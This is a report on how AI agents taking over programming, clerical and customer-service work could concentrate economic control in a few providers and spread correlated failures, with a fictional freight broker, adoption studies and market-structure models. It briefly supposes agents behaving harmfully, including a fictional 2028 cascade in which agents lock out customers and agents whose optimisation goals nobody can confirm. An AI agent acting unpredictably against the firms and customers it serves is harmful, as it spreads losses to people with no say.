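# Economic concentration and cascading failures from automation by general-purpose AI agents

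## What the concern is and the terms it needs

Companies have begun to give programming, clerical and service work to AI agents, which are software systems that carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. Most of these agents run on large AI models from a few suppliers. Researchers worry about two possible results. One is economic concentration, where a few suppliers' systems, whose behaviour nobody has fully specified, hold much of the practical power to decide what firms produce, buy, pay and change. The other is cascading failure, where a fault in those systems stops many firms at once and then affects customers and trading partners who never used them.

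The literature is young, and much of it consists of scenarios. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) wrote in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, that research on such risks was just beginning, and they worked mainly by constructing examples. Measurements exist for only some parts of the argument, so it helps to separate its parts before judging the whole.

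### Models, agents and the companies around them

The concern depends on foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as the common base for many products. In training, the developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through a neural network and adjusts the strength of its internal connections when its outputs are wrong. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Bommasani and colleagues call this emergence, meaning that the behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

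A model becomes useful when someone builds a system around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. An agent is a system with tools and a goal, and it works in a loop. The model receives the goal in ordinary language and produces a first step. The surrounding code, which engineers call scaffolding, carries out that step, for instance by opening a web page or changing a file, and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. The loop runs until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it.

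A chatbot produces text for a person, who then decides whether to do something such as book a truck, while an agent books the truck itself. Commercial products blur the line, since one chat window can both answer questions and start an agent. The important difference for this subject is whether anything changes in the world before a person reviews the system's output.

For decades, ordinary automation software has also acted without waiting for a person. Darius and colleagues point out that "agent" is an old and broad term in computing that covers both heating controllers and self-driving cars. They separate deterministic agents from probabilistic ones, whose actions have outcomes that nobody can predict. A payroll program is deterministic because a programmer wrote a rule for each case, and a case outside the rules normally produces an error message. An agent built on a foundation model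 will usually attempt the unfamiliar case. Firms want it for this ability, which also means they cannot be sure what it will do. From here on, "agent" means only an agent built on a foundation model.

The two kinds of company that matter most are providers, which train foundation models and sell access to them, and deploying firms, which use agents in their own operations. Often a software vendor rents the model from a provider and sells a finished product to the deploying firm. As Bommasani and colleagues noted, a different organisation can own each stage from the collection of training data to the final use. A deploying firm may therefore not know, for example, whose model its booking software depends on.

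### The chain of claims

The concern breaks into six claims.

1. **Work passes to agents.** Firms let agents do tasks that employees or older software used to do.
2. **Few providers supply them.** The agents of many firms run on the same few models. When many decision-makers rely on one model, or on models that share parts, the result is a monoculture.
3. **Decisions move with the work.** Economic control, the practical power to decide what a firm produces, buys, pays or changes, shifts towards the agents and their providers, whoever holds the legal title.
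4. **The behaviour is incompletely specified.** Neither the provider nor the deploying firm can state in advance what an agent will do in every case.
5. **Failures coincide.** They are correlated, which means that they occur together more often than independent chance would produce.
6. **Failures spread.** One firm's failure causes another's, and so on through sectors and supply chains.

A simple calculation shows what the fifth claim adds. If two firms' systems each fail independently in one hour out of a hundred, both will be down together in one hour out of ten thousand. If both firms instead depend entirely on one provider that fails at the same rate, they will be down together a hundred times as often.

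Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. Agents might do most clerical work while dozens of unrelated providers share the market. A handful of providers might supply every agent while people still approve each payment, so that agents do the work but people keep the decisions. Incomplete specification matters a great deal to who controls what but hardly at all to a plain outage, because even a perfectly understood model can't run when the provider's data centre has no power. A thousand firms may stop together without harming anyone else if their customers can wait. Evidence that firms are adopting agents quickly is therefore not, by itself, evidence that their failures will cascade.

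### An invented freight broker

The freight broker in this example and all its figures are invented. The broker owns no trucks. It matches companies that have goods to ship with trucking companies, called carriers, and keeps the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier receives. It arranges 300 loads in a ten-hour working day and keeps $200 on each. Agents from one provider take the bookings, send the invoices, pay the carriers, answer customers, and maintain the software that connects the broker to everyone else. Twenty-five employees handle disputes and the largest accounts. Suppose the provider's service stops at the start of business on Monday.

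In the first hour, about 30 requests go unanswered. Trucks already on the road keep moving because their drivers have their instructions. Most shippers wait, and a few with urgent goods call a competitor. Even if all those loads went elsewhere, the broker would lose only $6,000.

By the end of the day the employees are booking by telephone. If eight of them still know how and each can arrange 15 loads, they cover 120 of the 300, and the broker loses $36,000 in margin on the other 180. Drivers who find a locked gate get no reply. Some refrigerated food spoils, and a single claim for it can exceed the margin on dozens of loads.

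After five working days the broker has lost $180,000 in margin, but that is no longer its main problem. No invoices have gone out, so little money is coming in. Many of its carriers have a few trucks and a fuel bill due, and they stop accepting its loads because it has not paid them. Shippers sign with other brokers and may not return. The connection to a large customer's ordering system also needs a routine repair, but the agent that would make it is down with all the others.

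An outage is easier to notice than an error in the agent's work. If a model update caused the booking agent to misread delivery dates, the service would appear to work normally all day, and the employees would discover the problem when trucks arrived on the wrong morning. A fallback, meaning another way of doing the work by people or other software, helps only once somebody knows to switch to it.

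### Common shock and contagion

On that same Monday, the provider's service also stops at a rival broker, an insurance office and a hospital's billing department. This is a common shock, a single event that harms many systems at once because they share a component. The same organisations would have stopped even if they had never done business with one another. The shared component is a single point of failure, meaning that its loss stops everything that depends on it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes a deliberate version, in which attackers flood a widely used AI service with requests until it can no longer respond, harming public infrastructure that relies on it.

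A failure can spread even when every provider's service is running normally. Suppose the broker's agent sends a carrier the wrong pickup date. The carrier's scheduling agent, which runs on a different provider's model, accepts the date and takes a truck off another job, so a supermarket warehouse misses its delivery. This is called contagion, where a failure passes from one system to another through a link between them. The carrier would not have been affected if it had not dealt with the broker.

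Both ideas have a history in finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the study of systemic risk, the risk that a whole system breaks down, back to the bank failures of the 1930s. One definition it draws on describes contagion, in which an event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions. For AI, the sources of systemic risk it lists include the wide adoption of a single model and the failure of several models together because their developers used similar data or designs. A common shock can therefore reach customers of more than one provider.

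The right remedy depends on the kind of failure. A contract with a second provider would have let the broker keep working during Monday's outage, provided that the second model did not share the fault, but it would not have prevented the wrong pickup date. A rule requiring an employee to confirm every changed date would have caught that error, but it would not have helped during the outage.

Real events can combine a common shock with contagion. The article *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* opens with a fictional disaster set in 2028, in which a bug at one large provider takes down many internet services. The services' agents automatically start up servers at other cloud companies, where agents treat the rush as a cyberattack and lock out new customers. The bug is a common shock, and the lockout is contagion that harms firms with no connection to the original provider.

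### How the concern developed

Bommasani and colleagues, more than a hundred researchers gathered by Stanford University, set out the core argument in August 2021. They paired emergence with homogenization, the tendency to build many applications on the same few models. Almost all of the best language-processing systems of the time derived from a handful of models, so an improvement or flaw in one of those models spread to the systems built on it. Their chief worry was that applications would inherit bias from the models beneath them. The models they had in mind ranked search results and completed text, and few of them took actions.

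*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) applied the point to economics. If firms in many sectors build the same model into production, an error in it threatens a large amount of economic activity, and a market that tends towards few suppliers will not correct this without intervention. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of a government-backed review of the science, included a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It acknowledged that researchers had no established method for modelling the impact of such a failure or predicting how it would spread.

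A month later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, addressed agents in earnest, examining what happens when many AI systems interact. It lists network effects among seven factors that raise the risk. Under that heading it includes both contagion, the spread of errors from agent to agent, and common shock, the correlated failures of agents that share a model. It also stresses that groups of advanced agents were still rare.

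The 2026 edition of the safety report has a narrower scope and no separate section on concentration. Bengio and colleagues discuss reliance on a few models more briefly, as one of several problems that make AI hard to govern. They add that wider adoption had increased the number of places where things could go wrong.

### Grounds for doubt

Adoption may be slower or shallower than the argument requires. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that AI use was highly uneven across countries and that agents still made basic errors that limited their usefulness. The finding about errors goes out of date quickly because the models keep improving. Firms may be slower to change how they supervise agents, and a firm with a very capable agent can still require a signature on every payment.

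Competition among providers is another reason for doubt. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that new developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, had produced cheaper models that matched the best. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, to spread advanced capabilities at low cost. More suppliers would directly weaken the claim about concentration but would do less to prevent simultaneous failures. A model trained on another's outputs may have learned its mistakes too, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. Ten providers could therefore offer far fewer than ten independent chances of getting a booking right.

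Firms also adapt. The broker could sign with a second provider, train more employees to book by telephone, and cap the sums that an agent may commit. Bommasani and colleagues made the general point in 2021 that a flawed model may be tolerable if the people who build on it take suitable precautions. This is probably the most serious of the doubts, but the cost of the precautions weakens it. The broker would pay for the backup contract and the extra training every month and benefit only in a bad week, when much of the damage would fall on carriers and shippers who had no say in the decision.

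## How programming, clerical and service work passes to agents

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which of them a machine can do more cheaply. A billing clerk, for example, gathers documents, works out what a customer owes and writes the invoice. A firm hands one of these tasks to an agent when doing so costs less than having an employee do it, counting the time an employee spends instructing the agent, checking the result and correcting mistakes. Work therefore passes to agents one task at a time, and a firm can come to depend on them without abolishing any job titles.

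### The task model

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) expresses this comparison as a formula. Suppose a worker needs time M to do a step by hand and time C to instruct an AI system and check one attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. Success takes 1/q attempts on average, so the expected time with AI is C/q. The firm uses AI for the step when C/q is less than M.

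The figures below come from their numerical example. The trucking company's billing office, and the use of minutes as the unit, are invented here.

| Step | By hand | One check | Chance of success | Expected time with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the delivery records | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Work out charges for waiting time | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Write the invoice | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

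If the office decides on each step separately, only the last is worth giving to the agent. The clerk does the first two by hand, and an invoice takes 35.4 minutes instead of 39. But the office can instead let the agent do all three steps and check only the finished invoice. The chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%, so the expected time is 4 minutes divided by that figure, or 15.6 minutes. The agent now works out the waiting charges, although the clerk is better at it, because stopping to check that step would take longer than repeating the whole run.

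About three in four of the agent's drafts contain a mistake, and the calculated saving assumes that the clerk will find it in a four-minute look at the invoice. But a clerk who hasn't seen the delivery records may not notice a wrong waiting charge on a tidy invoice. If so, the clerk approves the invoice instead of repeating the run. The office then spends less than 15.6 minutes on it, and the customer gets a wrong bill.

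There is some evidence that firms hand over work in runs like this. Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined lists of the steps in many business processes with data on what people use Anthropic's AI models for. Steps done by AI were next to one another far more often than expected by chance, and among similar steps, those next to steps done by AI were more likely to be done by AI too. The researchers used a language model to order the steps for part of this work, but the result also held for processes that practitioners had ordered.

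The work an agent can't do limits how fast the whole job gets done. In an eight-hour day, a clerk can produce 12 invoices by hand and about 30 with the agent. Even if the agent were perfect and free, the clerk would still spend four minutes checking each invoice and could produce at most 120 a day. Only cutting the check could raise output further. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect pressure to cut checking throughout the economy, because computing keeps lowering the cost of doing a task while human time limits how cheaply anyone can verify it. They argue that firms will find it profitable to skip verification and leave others to bear part of the risk. Their model is theoretical and includes no measurements, but programming offers a partial test of it.

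### Programming

Agents have taken over a larger share of programming than of other office work, and the records are unusually good because developers store every change with its date and author. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of functions in the programming language Python in the United States. The estimate comes from a classifier trained to recognise AI-written functions and run on over 30 million sets of changes by some 160,000 developers. The resulting rise in output was 3.6%, according to the study's data release. Both figures date from January 2026 or earlier, so they don't cover agents that developers have adopted since.

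*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which another developer normally reviews before it goes into the product. The study covers the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end of the period about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

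AI probably did not cause all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusting for factors that affected everyone in the same month, they found a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Even there, adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant.

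Reviewers could not keep up as the volume of pull requests tripled and the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews with a written comment, the best sign that somebody had read the code, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. This is close to what Catalini and colleagues predicted, except that the company mostly replaced the human check with an automated one instead of dropping it. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But as He and colleagues acknowledge, that measure misses many defects and incidents, and it does not show how well the staff still know their own product.

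Open-source software often gets little review too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines pull requests that people made with AI's help and reports that 79% of those merged had received no review or comment from anyone else. Some of these projects may have had no one else to review the code.

AI tools have so far increased the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 people on the code-hosting site GitHub to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of saved changes by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases, meaning versions ready for people to use, by 30%.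 The paper also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They attribute the shrinking gains to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and at a value this low, more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version of their model, AI-written code A and human effort H have equal weight and both start at 1. Output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³) raised to the power −⅓. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

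These figures come largely from public projects and exclude the internal software that companies rely on, so they don't show how dependent a bank or a hospital has become on agents. They do suggest that people were still essential to releasing software in early 2026.

### Clerical work

Evidence on clerical work is thinner and mostly concerns AI that assists an employee. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie analysed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that use AI-based accounting software (Marginal Revolution, *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting*, 2025). Accountants who adopted AI supported 55% more clients a week. They moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as quality checks and talking to clients, and they closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. The tools were not randomly assigned, so these differences may exist because better-run firms adopted them first.

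The accountants kept supervising the software and handled the unusual cases themselves. CFO Dive reports that 62% of those surveyed worried about errors. On these figures, the software has taken over only a small part of the working day, 8.5%. The faster monthly close may create more dependence than that share suggests, because managers and lenders who get used to having the books a week earlier will be affected when the books are late.

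Personnel departments have handed a larger share of routine questions to AI agents. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles They Thought Robots*, IBM told reporters that its AskHR assistant resolves 94% of routine queries and passes the rest to people. The figure is IBM's own and covers simple questions.

### Customer service

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran one of the few randomised trials of an agent that deals with customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in August 2024 and involved 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. One group of workers supervised an agent that handled standard problems, while dealing with all other chats themselves. The other group handled all chats without the agent.

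The agent made chats shorter, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the chats it was eligible to handle. When it could not solve a technical problem, a worker could usually take over without harming service quality. Workers did worse when the software transferred a chat to them because the customer was already angry, writing fewer messages and making less effort to find a solution. A newer agent would fail less often, but workers would still find it hard to take over a job that has already gone wrong.

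The trial also shows that a well-publicised system may do little work. Fewer than 10% of chats were eligible for the agent. If it had stopped, the workers could probably have taken over its chats, and those who supervised it were giving the remaining chats better attention than before.

Some companies cut back on service staff after introducing AI, then reversed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its chatbot did the work of about 700 employees. According to the Associated Press' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, it began recruiting service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 service jobs in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and staff were working overtime.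 The bank reversed the cuts on 21 August and conceded that its assessment had been wrong.

Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, has a chatbot that handles about 47% of enquiries. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that the company retrained many of its service employees as interior design advisers instead of dismissing them. Ingka could presumably move some of them back to answering phones in an emergency.

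It is hard to know how common either course is. In a survey of 321 customer-service leaders, Gartner (2026), a research firm, found that 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to do so by early 2027, while 85% were widening their staff's duties. Only 20% had reduced staffing because of AI by October 2025, according to MHL News' *Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI Will Rehire* (2026). Gartner forecasts that half of the companies that blamed job cuts on AI will rehire for similar work by 2027.

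The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed about 2,000 American hiring managers, and 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* points out that this does not mean a third of all companies did so, and a staffing firm has an interest in the result. The reasons for rehiring are more useful than the 32% figure. Among managers whose organisations had rehired, 40% mentioned institutional knowledge that AI could not replace, and 38% a greater need for oversight than expected.

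The rehiring shows that firms can reverse the change while people who know the work are still looking for jobs. After ten years, firms may no longer be able to reverse it.

### What a firm loses besides payroll

As an agent improves, outages and mistakes may become rarer, but each outage does more damage because fewer people remain to do the work. Suppose the billing office must send 240 invoices a day, which takes 20 clerks by hand or eight with the agent. If the agent stops, those eight can write 98 invoices at their old speed, about 40% of the day's work. If the agent's work became perfect and two clerks could do all the checking, an outage would leave the office able to write only 25 invoices a day.

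The calculation also assumes that the remaining clerks know how to do everything the departed clerks did. Experienced employees often know things that nobody has recorded, such as which customer disputes every bill. After AI tools for quality control fell short, Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years. Charles Poon, Ford's head of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had paid too little attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers. Ford has not said that it dismissed all of these people because of AI, so the case is better evidence that their knowledge was valuable than that a layoff failed.

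Written procedures could preserve some of this knowledge. Alibaba's service workers followed decision trees that gave the approved response to each common problem, and the company kept using the trees after it introduced the agent. Many firms have nothing comparable. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that organisations spend too little time working out how their processes run and where people add value.

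Automation might improve a firm's record of how its work is done, because somebody has to explain the work before an agent can do it. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Codifier's Curse" for experts helping to make themselves replaceable by turning their experience into training data. The firm can then keep their knowledge after they leave. But instructions for an agent won't necessarily help a temporary worker do the job, especially if the steps require access to systems that only the agent normally uses.

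Skills that depend on practice are harder to preserve than written procedures. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that sustained reliance on AI can weaken developers' ability to evaluate and debug code. Wang and colleagues warn that employees who only supervise an agent may also lose skills over time, although a trial with 17 days of treatment could not have detected much of this loss.

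A field study of customer support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, summarised in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), suggests the opposite. Workers who received suggested replies from an AI system while they talked to customers became 15% more productive, and the gain was up to 30% among the less experienced. Those who followed the suggestions more often learned faster. Periods when the tool was unavailable were almost a direct test of whether workers could manage without it, and the benefit persisted.

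The difference is probably due to who does the work. Those support workers still conducted every conversation, so they practised all day with good examples in front of them. A clerk who approves finished invoices gets much less practice, and people the firm doesn't hire get none there. A firm can lose its ability to do a job even if no employee forgets anything, because the people who knew how have retired and nobody has replaced them. Studies of individual workers capture this part of the skills problem worst.

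Beginners learn by doing routine work, so a firm that automates this work ends up with fewer experts to check the machines. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". IBM's personnel chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, made the same point about entry-level hiring: "There's no pipeline. The well simply dries up." IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. Firms evidently see the danger, but training beginners costs money up front, and competitors can hire them away later.

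### Whether adoption is too shallow to matter

Much of this evidence supports the sceptics. Alibaba's agent could take fewer than one chat in ten, and the accountants moved less than a tenth of their time. Surveys can overstate the depth of adoption. Wang and colleagues cite one in which 35% of senior executives said their companies had adopted AI agents by 2023, when few systems met this report's definition of an agent. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, says in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that AI still usually speeds up a business application and is seldom a core part of it.

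There are also economic reasons to expect slow change. Charles Jones and his co-author Tonetti built a model in which tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. These tasks, which they call weak links, are like the bottleneck in the billing office. A summary of their presentation to Markus' Academy, a Princeton University webinar series, gives a delay of 75 years before AI could produce explosive growth.

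But the risk can be high even when growth is slow. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links limit the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, because damage to one link can disable a whole chain. His example is a malicious attack on the financial system or a virology laboratory, but ordinary breakdowns have the same asymmetry. If billing accounts for 5% of a company's labour, a free and perfect billing agent saves at most that 5%, but the company eventually runs out of cash if the agent stops and nobody can replace it.

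The share of work that agents do is a poor measure of how much a firm depends on them. AI now writes most of the code at the software company in He and colleagues' study, but the product its customers already use would keep running if every coding agent stopped, at least until it needed an urgent repair. An agent that releases payments or confirms deliveries may do far less work, yet the firm may have only hours to replace it if it stops. Systemic dependence requires many firms to have given agents such time-critical tasks and to have given up their fallback. The studies above show these conditions forming in some workplaces, but they don't show that the conditions exist across whole sectors.

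## Why few companies supply the agents

An agent product runs on a model, which runs on specialised chips in a data centre. Very few companies sell the chips or the data-centre capacity. The market for models is more competitive. Only a handful of developers can build the best ones, but they overtake one another every few months, and prices have fallen steeply. Whether that competition lasts depends mainly on training costs, how scarce computing power is, how much providers learn from customers' use, and how hard it is for customers to switch.

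### Training costs and scarce computing power

A provider pays once to train a model and then pays a little more each time someone uses it. If training costs F, running a task costs c, and customers buy q tasks, the average cost of a task is F/q + c. In a hypothetical example, training costs $1 billion and running a task costs 50 cents. A provider that sells 10 billion tasks has an average cost of 60 cents. A rival that has an equally good model but sells only 1 billion tasks has an average cost of $1.50. At a price of 70 cents, the larger provider makes $1 billion and the smaller one loses $800 million.

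Foundation models can reach a very large output, q, because one model serves many industries. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* gives the example of a model that writes holiday itineraries and also finds errors in code. Economists call the saving from using one model for several products an economy of scope.

The advantage of size shrinks as the market grows. If customers buy 100 billion tasks, ten providers can each sell 10 billion at an average cost of 60 cents, only 9 cents more than a monopolist's. The market can therefore support more providers if demand grows faster than the cost of training. But the economist Anton Korinek said in November 2024 that the effective computing power used to train models was growing tenfold a year, according to Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025). That measure normally counts better algorithms as well as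 more chips, so spending on training would have grown more slowly.

Competition can also keep prices too low to cover the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra (2024) noted in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the leading developers' prices seemed barely to cover the cost of running their models. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which rivals with near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. In the example above, that price is 50 cents, and every provider loses its whole $1 billion. Investors may cover such losses for years in the hope of later profits. If they stop, the weaker providers will close or merge. Low prices are therefore good evidence of competition today, but they are little help in predicting how many providers will be left in ten years.

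A company with enough money may still struggle to get chips, electricity and skilled staff. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. Few newcomers can compete with them for equipment.

Scarce computing capacity also holds back the leading provider, at least for a time. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model this with a congestion cost of κ/(1 − u) for each extra unit of use, where u is the share of the provider's capacity already in use and κ scales the cost. The cost is 2κ at half capacity, 10κ at 90% and 100κ at 99%. A provider with a popular model and full data centres must raise its price or turn customers away, and rivals with spare machines can take those customers.

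### Data gathered from use

When an agent does a job, it leaves a record of what it tried, what failed and what an employee had to correct. A developer can use these records to train a better agent, which does more jobs and leaves more records. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call this an automation feedback loop. Companies have always learned from experience, but according to Hadfield and Koh, agents keep improving with more data after people would have stopped learning from it, and a firm can copy each improvement to all of its agents. If the loop makes each further task cheaper, the firm that does the most work gains a cost advantage, and the market tends towards concentration.

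Hadfield and Koh's argument is largely about firms that deploy agents, so it raises the possibility that fewer firms could use agents as well as supply them. Since the 1930s, economists have explained the limits on firm size by the difficulty of coordinating people. Employees know things they can't easily explain, and managers have to make sure that they work. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to build them to have no reluctance to work. Hadfield and Koh point to a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which, as coordination costs fall, many specialised firms suddenly give way to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

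No measurements support this argument yet. It depends on firms being able to design agents that reliably do what they should, but Hadfield and Koh also warn that nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising. If agents need constant checking, large firms will still be hard to run. Cheap agents may also help small firms. Digital Watch's *OECD paper examines competition effects of AI adoption in downstream markets* summarises research suggesting that AI may lower barriers to entry. And as Hadfield and Koh acknowledge, a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power.

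Who benefits from the loop depends on who may use the records. If the freight broker keeps its booking records to itself, it can take them to another provider. If the provider may train on them, the records of every broker it serves help improve the same model, and a new provider starts with none of that data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study the loop formally in *Data-Driven Automation*, assuming that training data does not lose value over time and that firms can copy the resulting models internally and from one firm to another. The first assumption favours whoever has collected the most data. The second could spread the benefit widely, unless the model's owner charges for each copy.

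### When the data loop leads to monopoly

Zhang and Zhang try to find the point at which this loop turns competition into monopoly. They treat a trained model as "digital intelligence capital", whose value depends on how it compares with rival models. In their analysis, when prices are equal, a provider's market share is proportional to its model's capability raised to the power 2.5. Four equal providers would have 25% each. If one of them made its model 10% more capable, its share would rise to about 30%. It would then collect more data from use and could improve its model faster.

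Data also goes stale as customers' needs change. If it goes stale quickly compared with the rate at which the provider collects it, an early lead fades and the providers coexist. If the provider collects it fast enough, the lead keeps growing until one provider has the whole market. Zhang and Zhang give this condition for monopoly:

(ηQ / μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

Here Q is the amount of use, η the rate at which use becomes training data, D the stock of data, and μ the rate at which the data goes stale. The second term is customers' sensitivity to quality when there are N providers, and the third is how much extra data improves a model. On the right, δ₂ is the force that pulls providers back towards equality.

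The general idea is plausible, but the paper's numbers don't support its account of the threshold. Zhang and Zhang set η/μ at 1.2 and describe this as low enough for stable competition. But when the stock of data is steady, new data exactly replaces stale data, so ηQ equals μD and the first term of the condition is always 1. The other two terms are 1.875 and 0.845, so the product is about 1.58. This exceeds δ₂, which is 0.6, so the condition predicts monopoly regardless of the strength of the data loop. The condition also implies that a higher δ₂ favors competition, but elsewhere in the paper a higher δ₂ makes a lagging model lose value faster, which pushes providers further apart.

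In one of their simulations, one provider permanently raises its investment in research by 50% while the other three keep theirs at the usual level, and it has nearly the whole market within five years. Real competitors would probably respond by raising their own investment, finding a cheaper method or copying the leader. Each customer in the model also chooses a single provider, whereas customers who divided their work among several would divide the data too. Distillation would let a rival benefit from the leader's data without winning its customers.

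### The cost of changing provider

To make the agents work, the freight broker's employees wrote instructions for them, connected them to the booking and payment systems, and decided what each one may do. Much of this setup is specific to one provider's model, so if the broker changes provider, it has to adjust the instructions, set up the permissions again and test the new agents on real bookings.

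Suppose the broker pays $10,000 a month and a rival offers an equally good service for 20% less. If switching costs $30,000 in staff time and testing, the broker needs 15 months to recover that money. The OECD found that developers usually stay among those offering the best combination of price and performance for only a few months, so the rival may have lost its advantage by then. Frequent changes of leader can therefore make customers less willing to switch.

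Security may raise these costs. The OECD warns that as agents gain more access to firms' computer systems, customers may prefer bundles of agents and security software from large companies. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents of the same type could work better together, which would give the broker a reason to choose the type its carriers use. They also describe the opposite case, in which an agent competes better because it differs from the others.

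Agents could be easier to replace than older software. Instructions in ordinary language are easier to transfer than program code, and a coding agent might rebuild many of the connections. Developers have published common protocols that let agents from different companies work together. Testing a replacement is harder to avoid, because an agent that handles one broker's bookings correctly may still misread another's.

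### When one agent can take many jobs

A human freelancer who wins a large job has little time for others, which leaves work for competitors, but an AI agent can run in many copies and do all the jobs it wins. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) studies how this affects a market using AI-Work, a simulated freelance platform where agents either bid for jobs or spend a round training. The platform chooses winners by price and reputation.

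To study concentration, Chiu and colleagues used 100 agents that acted at random and averaged the results of 20 runs. As they allowed each agent to hold more jobs at once, the agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share. Variety in the work reduced this inequality, because each agent had a separate reputation for each type of job and could find a niche. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents receive the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent receives everything, was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types.

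That remedy may not work as well for foundation models. In AI-Work, an agent trains for one type of job at a time. A foundation model can be good at many types at once, so a single model might lead in most of the 64 niches. The simulation also counts agents, not the companies behind them. A market with a hundred equally successful agents would look very equal even if they all ran on one provider's model.

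In a second experiment, eight language models competed with two simple rule-based agents, and the two most successful models each took about 15% of the market. But the platform listed 16 jobs a round and let each agent take at most three, or about 19% of them, so the experiment could not have produced a monopoly.

### Concentration by layer

The OECD took the 2023 figures for chips and cloud computing (renting computers in someone else's data centre) from research by Gambacorta and Shreeti. The figures for models are the OECD's own.

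| Layer | Measure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors | 2023 |
| Cloud computing | The three largest companies had 74% of the world market | 2023 |
| Models | 47 developers of language models, 8 of them offering the best performance at some price | April 2026 |
| Agent products | No comparable figure | |

Graphics processors are the chips that do most of the computing for AI. The think tank cep, which published *Competition in GenAI*, cites another source's estimate that Nvidia's share of these chips is up to 92%. That figure excludes other AI chips, such as those Google designs, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing is lower. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) covers more of the supply chain, including chip manufacturers and their suppliers, and finds that one firm has a leading share at many levels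 of it.

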